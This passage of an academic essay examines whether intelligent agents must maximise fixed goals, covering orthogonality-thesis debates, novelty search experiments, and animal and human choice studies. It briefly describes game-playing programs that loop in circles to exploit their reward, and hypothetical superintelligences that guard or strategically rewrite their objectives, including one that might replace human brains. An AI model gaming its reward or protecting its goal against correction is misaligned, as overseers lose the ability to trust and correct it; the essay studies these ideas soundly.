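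### Whether moral knowledge would change the goal

The claim that an agent would exchange its goal for a better one assumes a standard of "better" that the agent would act on. Häggström writes that if the standard were moral, there would have to be objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to learn them, and learning them would have to make it act accordingly. He doubts that all three conditions hold but doesn't rule it out. He also notes that the true morality might not favour people. If it required agents to produce as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence might replace human brains with something that produces more of it.

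Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, concentrates on the step from knowledge to action. A superintelligence might write excellent papers on ethics and give sound moral advice without caring about any of it. *Moral internalists* deny that anyone can sincerely judge an act to be right without being moved to do it, and in a 2020 survey about 41 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics leaned towards internalism. But Dung understands internalism as a view about what counts as a moral judgement. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips, internalists will conclude that it wasn't making a sincere moral judgement, but they needn't conclude that it was unintelligent or that such a machine is impossible.

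People do change their aims, but Dung suggests that their final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they don't revise. Hunger strikers seem to be a counterexample, since they put a cause before food. His better point is that people and machines may differ. Programmers can use reinforcement learning to train a system to score highly on almost any reward function, however silly. Some programs that play video games have learned to move in circles forever because this earned more points than playing properly.

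That shows that skill at collecting a reward doesn't make the reward more sensible, but not that the reward becomes the system's own objective, since the score that shapes a system can differ from any score the system itself uses. Dung avoids this problem by counting certain patterns of behaviour as goals, so his evidence concerns systems produced by optimisation and need not show that those systems contain an optimiser. He also leaves open whether any reward at all could produce the very wide range of abilities a superintelligence would need.

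### Learning what a goal means

The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig argues that an AI with a general understanding of the world could be fully autonomous, meaning that it could decide its own goal. One of his reasons is that the AI understands its goal through its picture of the world, so the goal shifts as the picture changes. Someone who received an old instruction today to collect phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed was released in burning, would have to abandon it or guess what whoever wrote it would have wanted had they known that phlogiston does not exist. Precise definitions only postpone the difficulty, because they also depend on an understanding of the world. The definition of a metre, for instance, refers to light, a vacuum and a second, and so depends on physics. Bostrom also notes that an agent may have to restate its goal when its basic concepts change, but he treats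 this as carrying the old goal over into new terms. Whether the agent has kept its old goal or chosen a new one depends on how much freedom it has in restating it.

Totschnig's other reason is that a general intelligence would know what goals are. It would realise that a goal has force only if some value supports it, and would drop a goal that lacked such support. But Dung's distinction applies here too. An agent can understand that others consider its goal baseless without caring whether the goal has a basis. Totschnig would have to show that understanding goals includes caring whether they have a basis, and that is close to the point in dispute.

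A third philosopher, Steve Petersen (not the Petersen who defended preferential gaps), starts in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) from how vague even "maximise paperclips" is. It is unclear whether staples count, whether clips 20 nanometres long count, or whether an object still counts if all the paper, and everyone who could use it, has gone into making more of them. Nobody could program every answer in advance, so the agent must learn what its goal is.

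This raises a problem Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If the agent corrects its final goal by some further standard, that standard seems to have been its real final goal. If it has no further standard, the change is arbitrary and the agent hasn't learned anything. Petersen's solution is coherence, which he considers substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself. An agent whose aims both require and forbid tiny paperclips has to give something up, and so does one that wants to make them from a material it knows doesn't exist.

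Petersen extends coherence to an agent's plans over time. His example is Hortense, a character invented by Sharon Street, who cares about pain unless it will happen on a future Tuesday. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save on the anaesthetic, but knows that she will want to cancel when the day comes, so she has to hire thugs to drag her there. Bostrom uses a similar character of Derek Parfit's to show that an agent with an odd goal can still reason perfectly about means. Petersen replies that Hortense seems to change her goals twice a week, which breaks Bostrom's rule about goal-content integrity.

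From here Petersen argues that coherence leads to ethics. Software can copy and divide itself, so an intelligent program will see no sharp line between its later self and a descendant that continues its project. It will also see itself as continuing its designers' projects, and those projects as continuing other people's. It will therefore end up looking for aims that fit everyone's. This last step, from inheriting projects to sharing their aims, is the weakest, because a daughter may know exactly which career her parents planned for her and choose another without incoherence. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. He adds that the argument may fail for a goal simple enough to specify completely, such as making objects of a given alloy, shape and size.

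### Changing goals to make a deal

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) develop Bostrom's point about trust into a fuller theory in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. They argue that an AI has a reason to change its objective if it expects the change to serve the old objective better, if it cares how others treat it, and if others can at least partly see what its objective is.

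Suppose an AI promises Alice a reward if she helps it. It will make 8 paperclips if she helps and it breaks its promise, 6 if she helps and it pays her, and 2 if she refuses. Once she has helped, it does better by not paying. Alice foresees this and refuses, so the AI makes only 2. Now suppose the AI first rewrites its objective to subtract 5 points for a broken promise, and lets Alice see the change. Breaking the promise would then score 3 and paying would score 6, so Alice can trust the AI and helps. It makes 6 paperclips instead of 2, so the rewrite was the right choice by its original objective.

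A series of such changes can leave an agent working against its original objective, even though it approved each one. In another example, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each rewrites itself to value both products equally. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its objective. By the standard they now share, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe of paperclips. To prevent this, it should have made sure at the first change that it would never accept a later one that was worse by its original objective.

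Miller and colleagues expect no such changes in an AI powerful enough to ignore everyone else. But if many equally advanced AIs competed so fiercely that the slightest disadvantage was fatal, they might all end up with nearly the same objective, one suited to influencing their rivals. These arguments support only revision of an objective. The new objective is more useful to have but not worthier, and the agent remains a maximiser throughout.

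### Agents with no objective to protect

The argument for goal-content integrity assumes that an agent already ranks its possible future selves by a single objective, so it doesn't apply to an agent without one. Someone who can't rank a life in accounting against a life in music may let a good teacher persuade her to switch, because neither future looks worse to her. A satisficer can take up a new aim as long as the old one remains likely enough to be achieved. The light follower has no representation of its future self, so it will do nothing to stop a mechanic from rewiring it.

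Those who expect agents to drop their goals must say what standard the agents would use to do so. If the standard is a score, the agent has another objective, and Häggström would say it had that objective all along. Coherence is a better candidate for a standard that isn't an objective, because it can rule out some sets of aims without ranking the rest. But an agent that looked for the most coherent set of aims would be maximising coherence. To avoid this, it would have to stop once its aims no longer clashed badly, as a satisficer would.

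None of these standards gives an agent much reason to end up with no final goal. An agent normally protects its goal because changing it would make the goal harder to achieve, but the same reasoning might lead it to give the goal up. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that captures the paperclip maximiser and offers to build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it will switch to preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, the stronger AI will destroy every paperclip it finds. The maximiser agrees because this leads to more paperclips. It would agree just as readily if the condition were to erase its goal and adopt no other.

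A reflective agent that gave up its objectives might have nothing left to motivate it. Müller and Cannon mention that a superintelligent AI might lack motivation altogether, but they leave open whether that is possible. A common view is that an agent without a well-defined goal would either do nothing or act at random. This is roughly true of the route planner. Without its scoring rule, it could still list the routes to the lit room but could not choose between them. The light follower, which never had a scoring rule, would keep driving towards the lamp.

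An agent therefore needs a standard in order to choose by comparing options, but it can act without one. A maximiser that lost its objective could still behave purposefully if it had feedback, habits, minimum levels or a practice to act from. People seem to have plenty of these. A man who has given up his life's ambition still feeds the dog and visits his friends. Häggström says it is open to debate whether people have final goals. A machine built entirely around one objective might have nothing else to act from, unless it could generate new objectives, as some experimental programs do.

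## Experiments with search that has no target

In the example of the lit room, a training program kept whichever response tables brought the machine to the room soonest. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested a search that ignores where the machine is supposed to go, and on some tasks it succeeded far more often than a search guided by the goal. Their experiments test whether a system that reaches a goal must come from a process that rewarded getting closer to it. Because they concern the process that shapes a system, they bear mainly on products of optimisation.

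### Deception

An *evolutionary algorithm* breeds solutions to a problem. It starts with a population of random candidates, such as small neural networks that steer a robot. It gives each one a score, called its *fitness*, and fills the next generation with altered copies of those that score highest. If the robot has to get through a maze, an obvious measure of fitness is how close it ends up to the goal.

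Suppose, however, that a wall separates the goal from a dead end a metre away, and the real route first leads away from the goal. Robots that enter the dead end score well, and any small change that brings them back out lowers their score, so the search gets stuck. Researchers call this *deception*. Lehman and Stanley compare it to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get free, you must first push them together, which looks like the wrong direction.

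They call a problem deceptive if a reasonable algorithm that follows the score won't reach the goal in a reasonable time. Following the score therefore fails on deceptive problems by definition. The open questions are how many problems are deceptive and whether anything else works better on them.

### How novelty search works

*Novelty search* leaves the evolutionary algorithm as it is but replaces the fitness score. It works in three steps:

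1. Run each candidate and describe its behaviour in numbers. In the maze, the description is the place where the robot ended up.
2. Compare this with the behaviour of the current population and with an archive of behaviours that were unusual when they first appeared. The candidate's novelty is its average distance from its *k* nearest neighbours.
3. Breed from the candidates with the highest novelty, and add to the archive any whose novelty is above a set threshold.

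In symbols, if μ₁ to μₖ are the nearest neighbours of candidate *x*, then

novelty(x) = (1/k) × Σ distance(x, μᵢ)

If *k* is 3 and many robots have already ended up in the dead end, another robot that stops there might be 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 metres from its nearest neighbours, which gives it a novelty of 0.3. A robot that wanders into an empty corner, 7, 8 and 9 metres from its nearest neighbours, has a novelty of 8. The program breeds from the second robot even if the corner is far from the goal. It checks whether a robot has reached the goal only so it knows when to stop.

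The search doesn't have to try every possible network, because many different networks steer a robot to the same spot and the walls limit where it can go. Lehman and Stanley also used NEAT, a method that starts with small networks and gradually adds connections, so the search tends to find simple behaviours before complicated ones. A walking robot, for example, can fall over in a limited number of ways, and once the archive contains most of them, the easiest way to do something new is to stay upright for a while.

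### The maze and walking experiments

The maze robot had six sensors for the distance to the nearest wall and four that showed roughly which way the goal lay. Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with search that selected for closeness to the goal, keeping all other settings equal. As a control, they ran a version that chose parents at random. In a later test, they removed two outer walls of the hard maze so robots could leave it.

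| Maze | Runs per method | Solved by novelty search | Solved by closeness to the goal | Solved by random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Hard | 40 | 39 | 3 | 4 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 100 | 5 | 2 | not tried |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 robot trials on average, while the search that rewarded closeness to the goal needed about 56,000. In the hard maze, rewarding closeness worked no better than choosing at random.

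Other researchers have found the same pattern. In *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), novelty search solved a hard maze in 93 of 100 runs, while search by closeness to the goal never solved the most deceptive one. *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022) reports that search by closeness failed in all 50 runs on each of two harder mazes, though novelty search solved one of these in only 14 runs.

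Mazes with dead ends near the goal suit novelty search very well, so Lehman and Stanley also tested it on a simulated robot with two legs. The robot had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could, and its network's only input was a signal from each foot when it touched the ground. In novelty search, walks were compared by the robot's position at every second. Over 50 runs, the robots found by novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 metres for search that rewarded distance. The best walked 13.7 metres and 6.8 metres respectively. More than 40 per cent of the runs that rewarded distance got stuck with robots that took fewer than four steps, because lunging forward and falling covers more ground than a first clumsy attempt at walking. Novelty search had a much smaller advantage here than in the hard maze.

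### Quality-diversity search

Novelty search does not favour small improvements to a solution it has already found, because a robot that walks slightly faster than an earlier one, for example, is hardly new. Lehman and Stanley therefore suggest using novelty to find rough solutions and an ordinary objective to refine them. They also report that in a 2009 replication by Mouret, novelty alone solved the maze fastest, but combining novelty with closeness to the goal produced more exact solutions.

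*Quality-diversity* algorithms develop this idea by searching for many kinds of behaviour and a good example of each. *Evolving a diversity of virtual creatures through novelty search and local competition* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) describes an early version. In local competition, a candidate competes only with others that behave similarly. A creature that hops three metres survives if the other hoppers manage only two, even if a runner covers ten. The search produces a collection of gaits, which is useful for a robot that may lose a leg and need another way to move.

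Such a search has no single target, but it optimises within each kind of behaviour, so it departs less from the usual approach than novelty search does.

### The claim about ambitious goals

In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley argue that searching directly for most ambitious objectives doesn't lead to them, because the *stepping stones* to a remarkable result seldom resemble it. People descend from flatworms, but nobody trying to breed a person would have selected flatworms for their likeness to one. Evolution, mathematics, art and technology all keep producing new things without a single final goal.

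Lehman and Stanley's most unusual evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from a set of variations. Anyone could continue from a picture someone else had published. Users found pictures that looked like cars, faces and butterflies, but the immediate ancestors of these pictures mostly looked like something else. People who tried to breed a particular kind of picture often failed. Lehman and Stanley add that when Woolley and Stanley set finished pictures as targets, the same algorithm couldn't effectively breed them again.

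This comparison somewhat favours search without a target, because Picbreeder's users succeeded if they found any recognisable picture, whereas a search with a target had to find a particular one. The same applies to evolution, which might have produced many other remarkable animals instead. Picbreeder's users also had aims of their own, since they chose the pictures they found attractive at each step. They had no common objective, but they may often have chosen by comparing pictures.

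To test the claim more directly, Lehman and Stanley generated 360 random mazes, four for each of 90 shortest-route lengths, and ran every method ten times on each maze. Novelty search solved significantly more mazes than search by closeness to the goal. All the methods did worse as the shortest route got longer, though novelty search declined less, and none reliably solved many mazes with a shortest route longer than 80 squares.

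The evidence therefore supports the weaker claim that rewarding apparent progress can be a poor way to reach a goal when the route to it is indirect. It doesn't show that ignoring ambitious goals is usually the best way to reach them. The engineers who put people on the Moon were aiming at it, although they worked out the intermediate steps and didn't just favour rockets that got closer. Lehman and Stanley themselves say it would be a mistake to conclude that novelty search is "better" than search with an objective.

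### Whether novelty is an objective

Lehman and Stanley accept that novelty search maximises a novelty score, but they deny that novelty is an objective in the usual sense. An objective describes where the search should go, while novelty favours no particular place and depends on what the search has already found.

That is a good reason to distinguish novelty from a target, but novelty search still optimises. The program scores candidates and keeps those with the highest scores, so it is an internal optimiser. The score depends on the history of the search, like the reward for pressing a different button from the last one.

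Wiegand (2020), in *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, argues that the search also has a fixed objective if we look at the archive as a whole, which is to cover as much of the space as possible while keeping its points well apart. He ran a simplified novelty search 50 times for 500 generations in an unbounded five-dimensional space. At first the archive spread out, but later the program added points only within the region it had already explored. If novelty search were as open-ended as its supporters say, the archive should have kept spreading. Wiegand measured distances between the candidates' descriptions, or "genes", instead of between their behaviours, so his result shows only that such a search can settle down.

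### What the experimenter contributes

In novelty search, the experimenter has to recognise a solution. If nobody stopped the program, it would keep searching after a robot reached the goal, looking for robots that end up in slightly different places. If someone moved the goal during the search, the program wouldn't adjust its search, though it might still produce a robot that reaches the new goal. By the usual test of goal-directed behaviour, only the program and the experimenter together are pursuing the goal.

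The experimenter also decides how to describe behaviour. *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* points out that this choice requires prior knowledge of the task. In the maze, the goal is a place, and the program describes each robot by where it ended up. This directs the search towards differences that matter for success, even though it doesn't specify which place is the goal.

Novelty search can work with a rough description of a robot's behaviour, as long as the description keeps the differences that matter. Lehman and Stanley tested two rough descriptions in the hard maze. When they divided the maze into a grid of 16 squares and recorded only the square in which a robot stopped, the search took about three times as many trials but still succeeded. When they recorded only the robot's distance from the goal, the search solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs. That description treats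 a robot in the dead end and one on the real route as the same if they are equally far from the goal, so the search may discard the one on the real route because it does not seem new.

### Larger spaces of behaviour

The advantage of novelty search might also disappear when there are too many ways to be new. Lehman and Stanley recorded a robot's position 200 times on its way through the hard maze, giving a description of 400 numbers, and found no significant loss of performance. But *BR-NS* (2021) considers the usual distance between nearest neighbours problematic for descriptions with many dimensions.

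Removing the two outer walls hurt the search far more than lengthening the description of the robot's behaviour from 2 numbers to 400. Success fell from 39 runs in 40 to 5 in 100, because a robot could now do something new by driving off in a slightly different direction. The length of the description seems to matter less than whether the robot has endless easy ways to do something new without learning about the maze. With 400 numbers, the walls still limited what it could do. Many real tasks have no such walls, so the experimenter would have to add restrictions. Rewarding closeness to the goal wouldn't have helped, since it solved the open maze in only 2 runs of 100.

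These experiments are about how to find a solution, and they provide little evidence about what goal, if any, the solution itself has. Lehman and Stanley tested each robot only in the maze they had bred it for. To find out whether the robot itself pursues the goal, one would have to move the goal and see whether the robot follows it.

### An agent that sets its own objectives

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, asks where an agent's objectives come from, since people constantly invent new ones. Bruce Masters, for example, set a record in 2014 for having visited 46,495 pubs. Gershman also describes an experiment in which Chu and Schulz attached pencils to a wall, some within easy reach of children and some so high that the children had to jump for them. Most children told to fetch a pencil took an easy one, but children told to play preferred to jump. The children who jumped had given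 themselves a harder goal and then pursued it sensibly.

Gershman proposes that an agent could choose its goals by a *subjective function*, a higher-order objective that refers to the agent's own state and not to any outside task. His example is *expected prediction error*, or how much better the agent expects to do than it has estimated. At each step,

prediction error = reward + estimated value of the next situation − estimated value of the present one

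Over three steps, ignoring any discount for delay, the total is

(r₁ + V₁ − V₀) + (r₂ + V₂ − V₁) + (r₃ − V₂) = r₁ + r₂ + r₃ − V₀

The estimates in between cancel, which leaves the reward the agent gets minus its original estimate, V₀. If the goal and the estimate are fixed, V₀ is a constant, so maximising prediction error is the same as maximising reward. The new function makes a difference only when the agent chooses between goals.

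Suppose a juggler gets a reward of 1 for keeping the balls in the air, and chooses the number of balls with the largest expected error, meaning the success rate she would reach minus her current estimate. With two balls, she correctly estimates her chance of success at 0.95, so the expected error is 0. With seven, she estimates 0.05 but would never succeed, so the error is −0.05. With three, she estimates 0.3 but would reach 0.6 after some practice, so the error is 0.3, and she chooses three. Once her estimate rises to 0.6, the error disappears and she moves on to four. She cannot cheat by counting everything as success, because she would soon come to expect it.

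The sign of the error matters because, as Gershman points out, agents that seek out any surprise, good or bad, may spend a lot of time in unpleasant situations. Some earlier programs worked this way. Others that look for large errors can get stuck wherever things are unpredictable, as if watching a screen of random dots.

Gershman hasn't built an agent of this kind. He reports no simulation and says the theory is not yet fully worked out as a practical algorithm. The program he considers closest to it, by Parker and Sheppard (2025), favours actions with high expected prediction errors but doesn't choose goals. One difficulty in building the agent is that it must expect its own estimates to be too low, and an agent that knew this would normally correct them. The juggler can avoid correcting hers if she bases her estimate on past performances and separately keeps track of how fast she has been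 improving, but a designer would have to keep the two apart.

Even if the agent worked, its purpose would still depend on an objective. It would go from three balls to four and perhaps on to the violin, and none of these would be its final goal, but it would choose each by the same score. Gershman notes that one can rewrite the arrangement as a single decision problem in which choosing a goal is just another action. Häggström's reply about the paperclip maximiser would also apply, since the agent's real objective would have been expected prediction error all along.

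## Experiments on choice in animals and people

A hungry rat may press a lever because it wants the food, or only because it has learned to press whenever it sees the lever, much as the response table turns left whenever it is at the lift. The two explanations predict the same behaviour until the food loses its value, so psychologists test between them by devaluing the food and checking whether the rat still presses.

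### Telling a goal from a habit

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, reported the first results of this test, which psychologists call *outcome devaluation*. It had three steps:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also received a second kind, which came whether they pressed or not.
2. One group of rats acquired an aversion to the food they had worked for, because an injection made them ill after they ate it. A control group acquired an aversion to the free food in the same way.
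3. All the rats returned to the lever, which now delivered nothing.

Rats pressed the lever less than the control group did if they had an aversion to the food they had worked for. The control rats had been ill too, and later tests showed that their aversion was about equally strong, so illness alone can't explain the difference. The lever delivered no food during the test, so the rats couldn't learn then that pressing now led to something unpleasant. They must have learned separately that pressing brings this food and that this food is bad, and then combined the two.

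De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that an animal passes the test only if it knows what its action leads to and can use the outcome's current value to decide whether to act. Neither condition requires the animal to maximise anything. A rat would pass if it pressed a lever whenever pressing brought something it wanted, without comparing pressing with any other action. The test therefore shows that an animal's behaviour depends on a goal, but not that the animal is an internal optimiser.

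Some evidence suggests that rats don't evaluate a whole course of action at once. In experiments by Balleine and Dickinson in the early 1990s, thirsty rats that had fallen ill after drinking sucrose kept pressing a lever for it unless they had tasted it again since the illness. Rescorla, however, found that rats cut back without a second taste. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, suggest that whether rats need the second taste depends on how close the action is to the reward. Their rats had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sucrose. After a single illness, the rats performed the second action less but the first as often as before. In another experiment, tasting the sucrose again reduced the first action as well. A planner that knew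 the sucrose was now bad would have had no reason to begin the sequence. For the first action, the rats seem to have relied on a value they remembered from their last taste.

Dickinson later added a second criterion, that a goal-directed animal must be sensitive to whether its action causes the outcome. An experimenter can test this by changing which action brings the food. Okasha thinks this criterion is too strict, because an animal could act on something like a belief and a desire without being able to learn a new causal connection.

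### How habits form

In 1982 Adams reported that longer training can remove the effect of devaluation. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after the food had made them ill, but rats that had earned 500 pressed just as much, even though they would no longer eat the food. Psychologists call such behaviour a *habit*, and usually explain it as a direct link between a situation and a response.

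Whether a behaviour becomes a habit depends on more than the amount of training. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes rats that could earn food by pressing a lever only while a tone was on. After 66 sessions and more than 1,000 rewards, they still pressed less once the food had made them ill, although about 360 rewards can be enough to form a habit when the lever works all the time. The rats earned food during only about half of the tones. When they could earn some during every tone, they did form a habit. Bouton's explanation is that animals pay less attention to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable. An unexpected reward or a change of surroundings can make the behaviour goal-directed again, so the goal is apparently still available. The order in which goal-directed behaviour and habit appear can also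 vary. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (Iguchi, 2017) reports rats that were sensitive to devaluation in the middle of training, but not at the beginning or late on.

Researchers have had much more trouble producing habits in people. In one of de Wit and colleagues' experiments, 74 students learned to press a pedal to prevent an electric shock to the wrist. Some practised twice with each signal and others practised 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that this wrist would receive no more shocks. Longer practice didn't make students more likely to keep pressing the useless pedal. Longer training also had no effect in four further experiments, two of which were attempts to repeat a 2009 study that had found an effect.

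Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, had more success with a smartphone game that let people look for gold, worth real money, whenever they liked. On the third or tenth day, the game announced that the player's warehouse was full, so any more gold that day would be worthless, while each visit still cost a little. They estimated that visits fell by almost 90% after short training and by about 75% after long training. But an index of how much each person adjusted did not differ between short and long training, so this evidence for habits is not very strong.

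People who fail the test may also be pursuing the goal. In some studies, participants ate one snack until they were full and kept pressing a key to earn more of it. They may have acted from habit, or they may have wanted to take the snack home. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, therefore told 107 students that a reward which had earned them money would now cost them money. Two thirds of the students clearly adjusted their behaviour, and most of the others adjusted somewhat. Longer training didn't make them more rigid. After three days of training, 77 per cent clearly adjusted, compared with 56 per cent after one day. Those who adjusted least tended to be those who still rated the reward as fairly pleasant. The researchers found the same connection when they reanalysed two earlier studies that used food.

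Time pressure may reveal habits that people normally override. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, people who had practised one set of responses for longer favoured it when they answered within about a second, but hardly at all when they took two or three seconds. People seem to have both habits and goals, and can often control the habit well enough to act on the goal.

### Circular choices

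Passing a devaluation test only requires caring about an outcome. Other experiments test whether people's choices among outcomes fit a utility function, and so whether those choices can be described as maximising something. The choices can fail to fit because the outcomes are sums of money or simple gambles rather than whole histories.

Amos Tversky, in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), looked for people whose choices went round in a circle. He used five gambles:

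| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7 in 24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8 in 24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9 in 24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10 in 24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11 in 24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The chances appeared as shaded parts of a wheel, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Tversky expected some people to choose between neighbours by the prize, and so to prefer a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e. But he expected them to prefer e to a, because the difference in the chances would be too obvious to ignore. He tested 18 students, picked eight who showed signs of this pattern and had them choose between each pair 20 times. Most of the eight chose roughly as he had predicted. Afterwards, the great majority said that people's preferences are and should be transitive.

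Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that such results don't show circular preferences. The students didn't choose the same way every time, so their preferences may have changed from one trial to the next while forming a proper ranking at each moment. No ranking can put a above b, b above e and e above a all at once, though it can satisfy two of the three. Averaged over many trials, a person who always has some ranking must therefore satisfy

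P(a over b) + P(b over e) + P(e over a) ≤ 2

where P is the share of trials on which the person chooses the first gamble. Someone who makes each of these choices 65 per cent of the time has a total of 1.95. Her usual choices go round in a circle, but she may have had a transitive ranking on every trial, just as Bales's three board members each have one while their majority votes go round in a circle. If she made each choice 80 per cent of the time, the total would be 2.4, and no mixture of rankings could explain it. When Regenwetter and colleagues applied conditions of this kind to Tversky's data and to more than 20 other studies, many of the results turned out to be consistent with transitive preferences.

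The psychologist Michael Birnbaum replied that averages can also hide circular preferences. Suppose someone prefers a to b, b to e and e to a on half the trials, and has the opposite preferences on the other half. Her preferences are always circular, but she makes each choice 50 per cent of the time, so the three shares total only 1.5. To detect this, researchers would have to look at which choices she makes together. The dispute leaves fairly little evidence that many people have stable circular preferences, at least between gambles like Tversky's.

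### The Allais problem

There is better evidence that people break the independence axiom. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais published a problem that we can present as two lotteries with 100 tickets each and prizes in millions of francs.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

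People first choose between A and B, and then between C and D. Many choose A, which makes them rich for certain, and D, because a 10 per cent chance of 500 million seems better than an 11 per cent chance of 100 million. But tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. If we ignore them, the two choices are identical. In terms of utility,

EU(A) − EU(B) = EU(C) − EU(D) = 0.11 × U(100) − 0.10 × U(500) − 0.01 × U(0)

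If this number is positive, the person should choose A and C, and if it is negative, B and D. No assignment of utilities to the prizes makes both A and D the better options.

Daniel Kahneman and Tversky gave 72 people a similar problem with smaller, imaginary prizes in *Prospect Theory* (1979). In the first choice 82 per cent took the certain prize, and in the second 83 per cent took the riskier option, so most of them must have broken the axiom. But Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko reviewed 81 experiments in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (2022) and called the finding fragile. It is most likely to appear with large imaginary prizes, and some versions of the problem reverse it.

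The statistician Leonard Savage, who had defended the axioms, first chose A and D. He then set out the tickets in a table like the one above, decided he had made a mistake, and changed his mind. Other people keep their choices, perhaps because winning nothing feels worse when they have turned down a certain fortune than when they would probably have won nothing anyway. If we count that regret as part of the outcome, choosing A and D can maximise expected utility. Counting regret is reasonable if it matters to them, but not if we add it only to make the theory fit.

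### Measuring consistency

Most people's choices fall somewhere between perfect consistency and near-randomness. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman (2014) measured how consistently more than 1,000 Dutch adults made choices. Each person divided money between two accounts 25 times, knowing that only one account would pay out and that each was equally likely to be chosen. The exchange rate between the accounts changed each time.

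Suppose a woman has 100 to spend, and a euro in the red account costs 1 while a euro in the blue account costs 2. She puts 20 in red and 40 in blue, although 40 in red and 20 in blue would have cost only 80. Later the prices are reversed, and she chooses 40 in red and 20 in blue, although her first choice would now have cost only 80. Each time she passes up a cheaper option that she picks the other time. No utility function that rises with the amount in each account fits both choices. The contradiction disappears if we count only options that cost less than 80 per cent of her budget as rejected, so her consistency score is 0.8, where 1 is perfectly consistent.

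The average score was 0.88. People with higher scores tended to be wealthier, even after the researchers allowed for income and education. This might mean that consistent people manage money better, but the study can't show which causes which.

A high score means that some utility function fits a person's choices, but not that she maximises expected utility. In *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, Federico Echenique, Taisuke Imai and Kota Saito examined these and other data, and found many people who scored high but whose choices did not fit expected utility. A perfect score also doesn't show how someone chooses. A man who always puts equal amounts in both accounts would score 1, because this makes the smaller of the two amounts as large as possible. But he may be following a rule of thumb, without comparing different ways to divide the money.

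### Watching people search

To find out how people reach a choice, researchers have to observe more than the choice itself. Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin (2011) did this in *Search and Satisficing*. Students saw a list of up to 40 options, each a sum written out in words, such as "four plus eight minus three". An option was worth its total in dollars, so the best option was the same for everyone, but finding it took effort.

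The students could select an option at any time and change their selection as often as they liked. They were paid for whichever option they had selected at a random moment within two minutes. They therefore had an incentive always to select the best option they had found so far, and the record of their selections showed how the search progressed.

The students often missed the best option, especially when the list was long or the sums were hard. But when they changed their choice, they usually switched to an option worth more, which suggests that they were working through the list one sum at a time. Most students behaved much like Simon's satisficers and stopped once an option reached their aspiration level.

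The experiment also tests whether such levels depend on the effort of searching, as resource rationality predicts. If each sum takes the same effort to work out, the best level should be lower for harder sums but should not depend on how many options are left. The students settled for less when the sums were harder. They also held out for more when the list was longer, which the simple theory of optimal search doesn't predict. Their stopping rule was sensible but not the best one, at least if effort was the only drawback of searching.

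The students still compared each new sum with the one they had selected, and kept the larger. They were internal optimisers among the options they had examined, but they usually stopped before examining all of them.

### How much maximisation the evidence allows

The people in these experiments were intelligent and wanted to win money, and many of them broke the axioms. Pursuing a goal intelligently therefore doesn't require maximising expected utility over prizes exactly. It might still require coming close, because people make mistakes even when they know what they want.

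Mistakes can easily look like circular preferences. Suppose a woman ranks three gambles consistently but picks the wrong one of any pair 15 per cent of the time. If she chooses once from each pair, her three choices will form a circle about 13 per cent of the time. A single circle is therefore weak evidence against maximisation, which is why Tversky repeated each choice 20 times.

The Allais pattern is harder to explain by mistakes. For someone who maximises expected utility, the difference between A and B is the same as the difference between C and D, so she should make mistakes equally often in both choices. The shares of people who choose A and D should then add up to 100 per cent, but in Kahneman and Tversky's version the corresponding shares added up to 165 per cent. A defender of the theory can assume that people make fewer mistakes when one option is certain, and some models of this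 kind fit the data. But much of the explanation then depends on the assumed mistakes, and the theory predicts less unless someone measures them independently.

Kahneman and Tversky's theory keeps a form of maximisation. It replaces each probability with a weight, and overweights small probabilities. The 1 per cent risk of getting nothing under B then counts for more than 1 per cent, while the difference between 10 and 11 per cent hardly counts, so A can score higher than B, and D higher than C. People who choose A and D may be maximising something other than expected utility.

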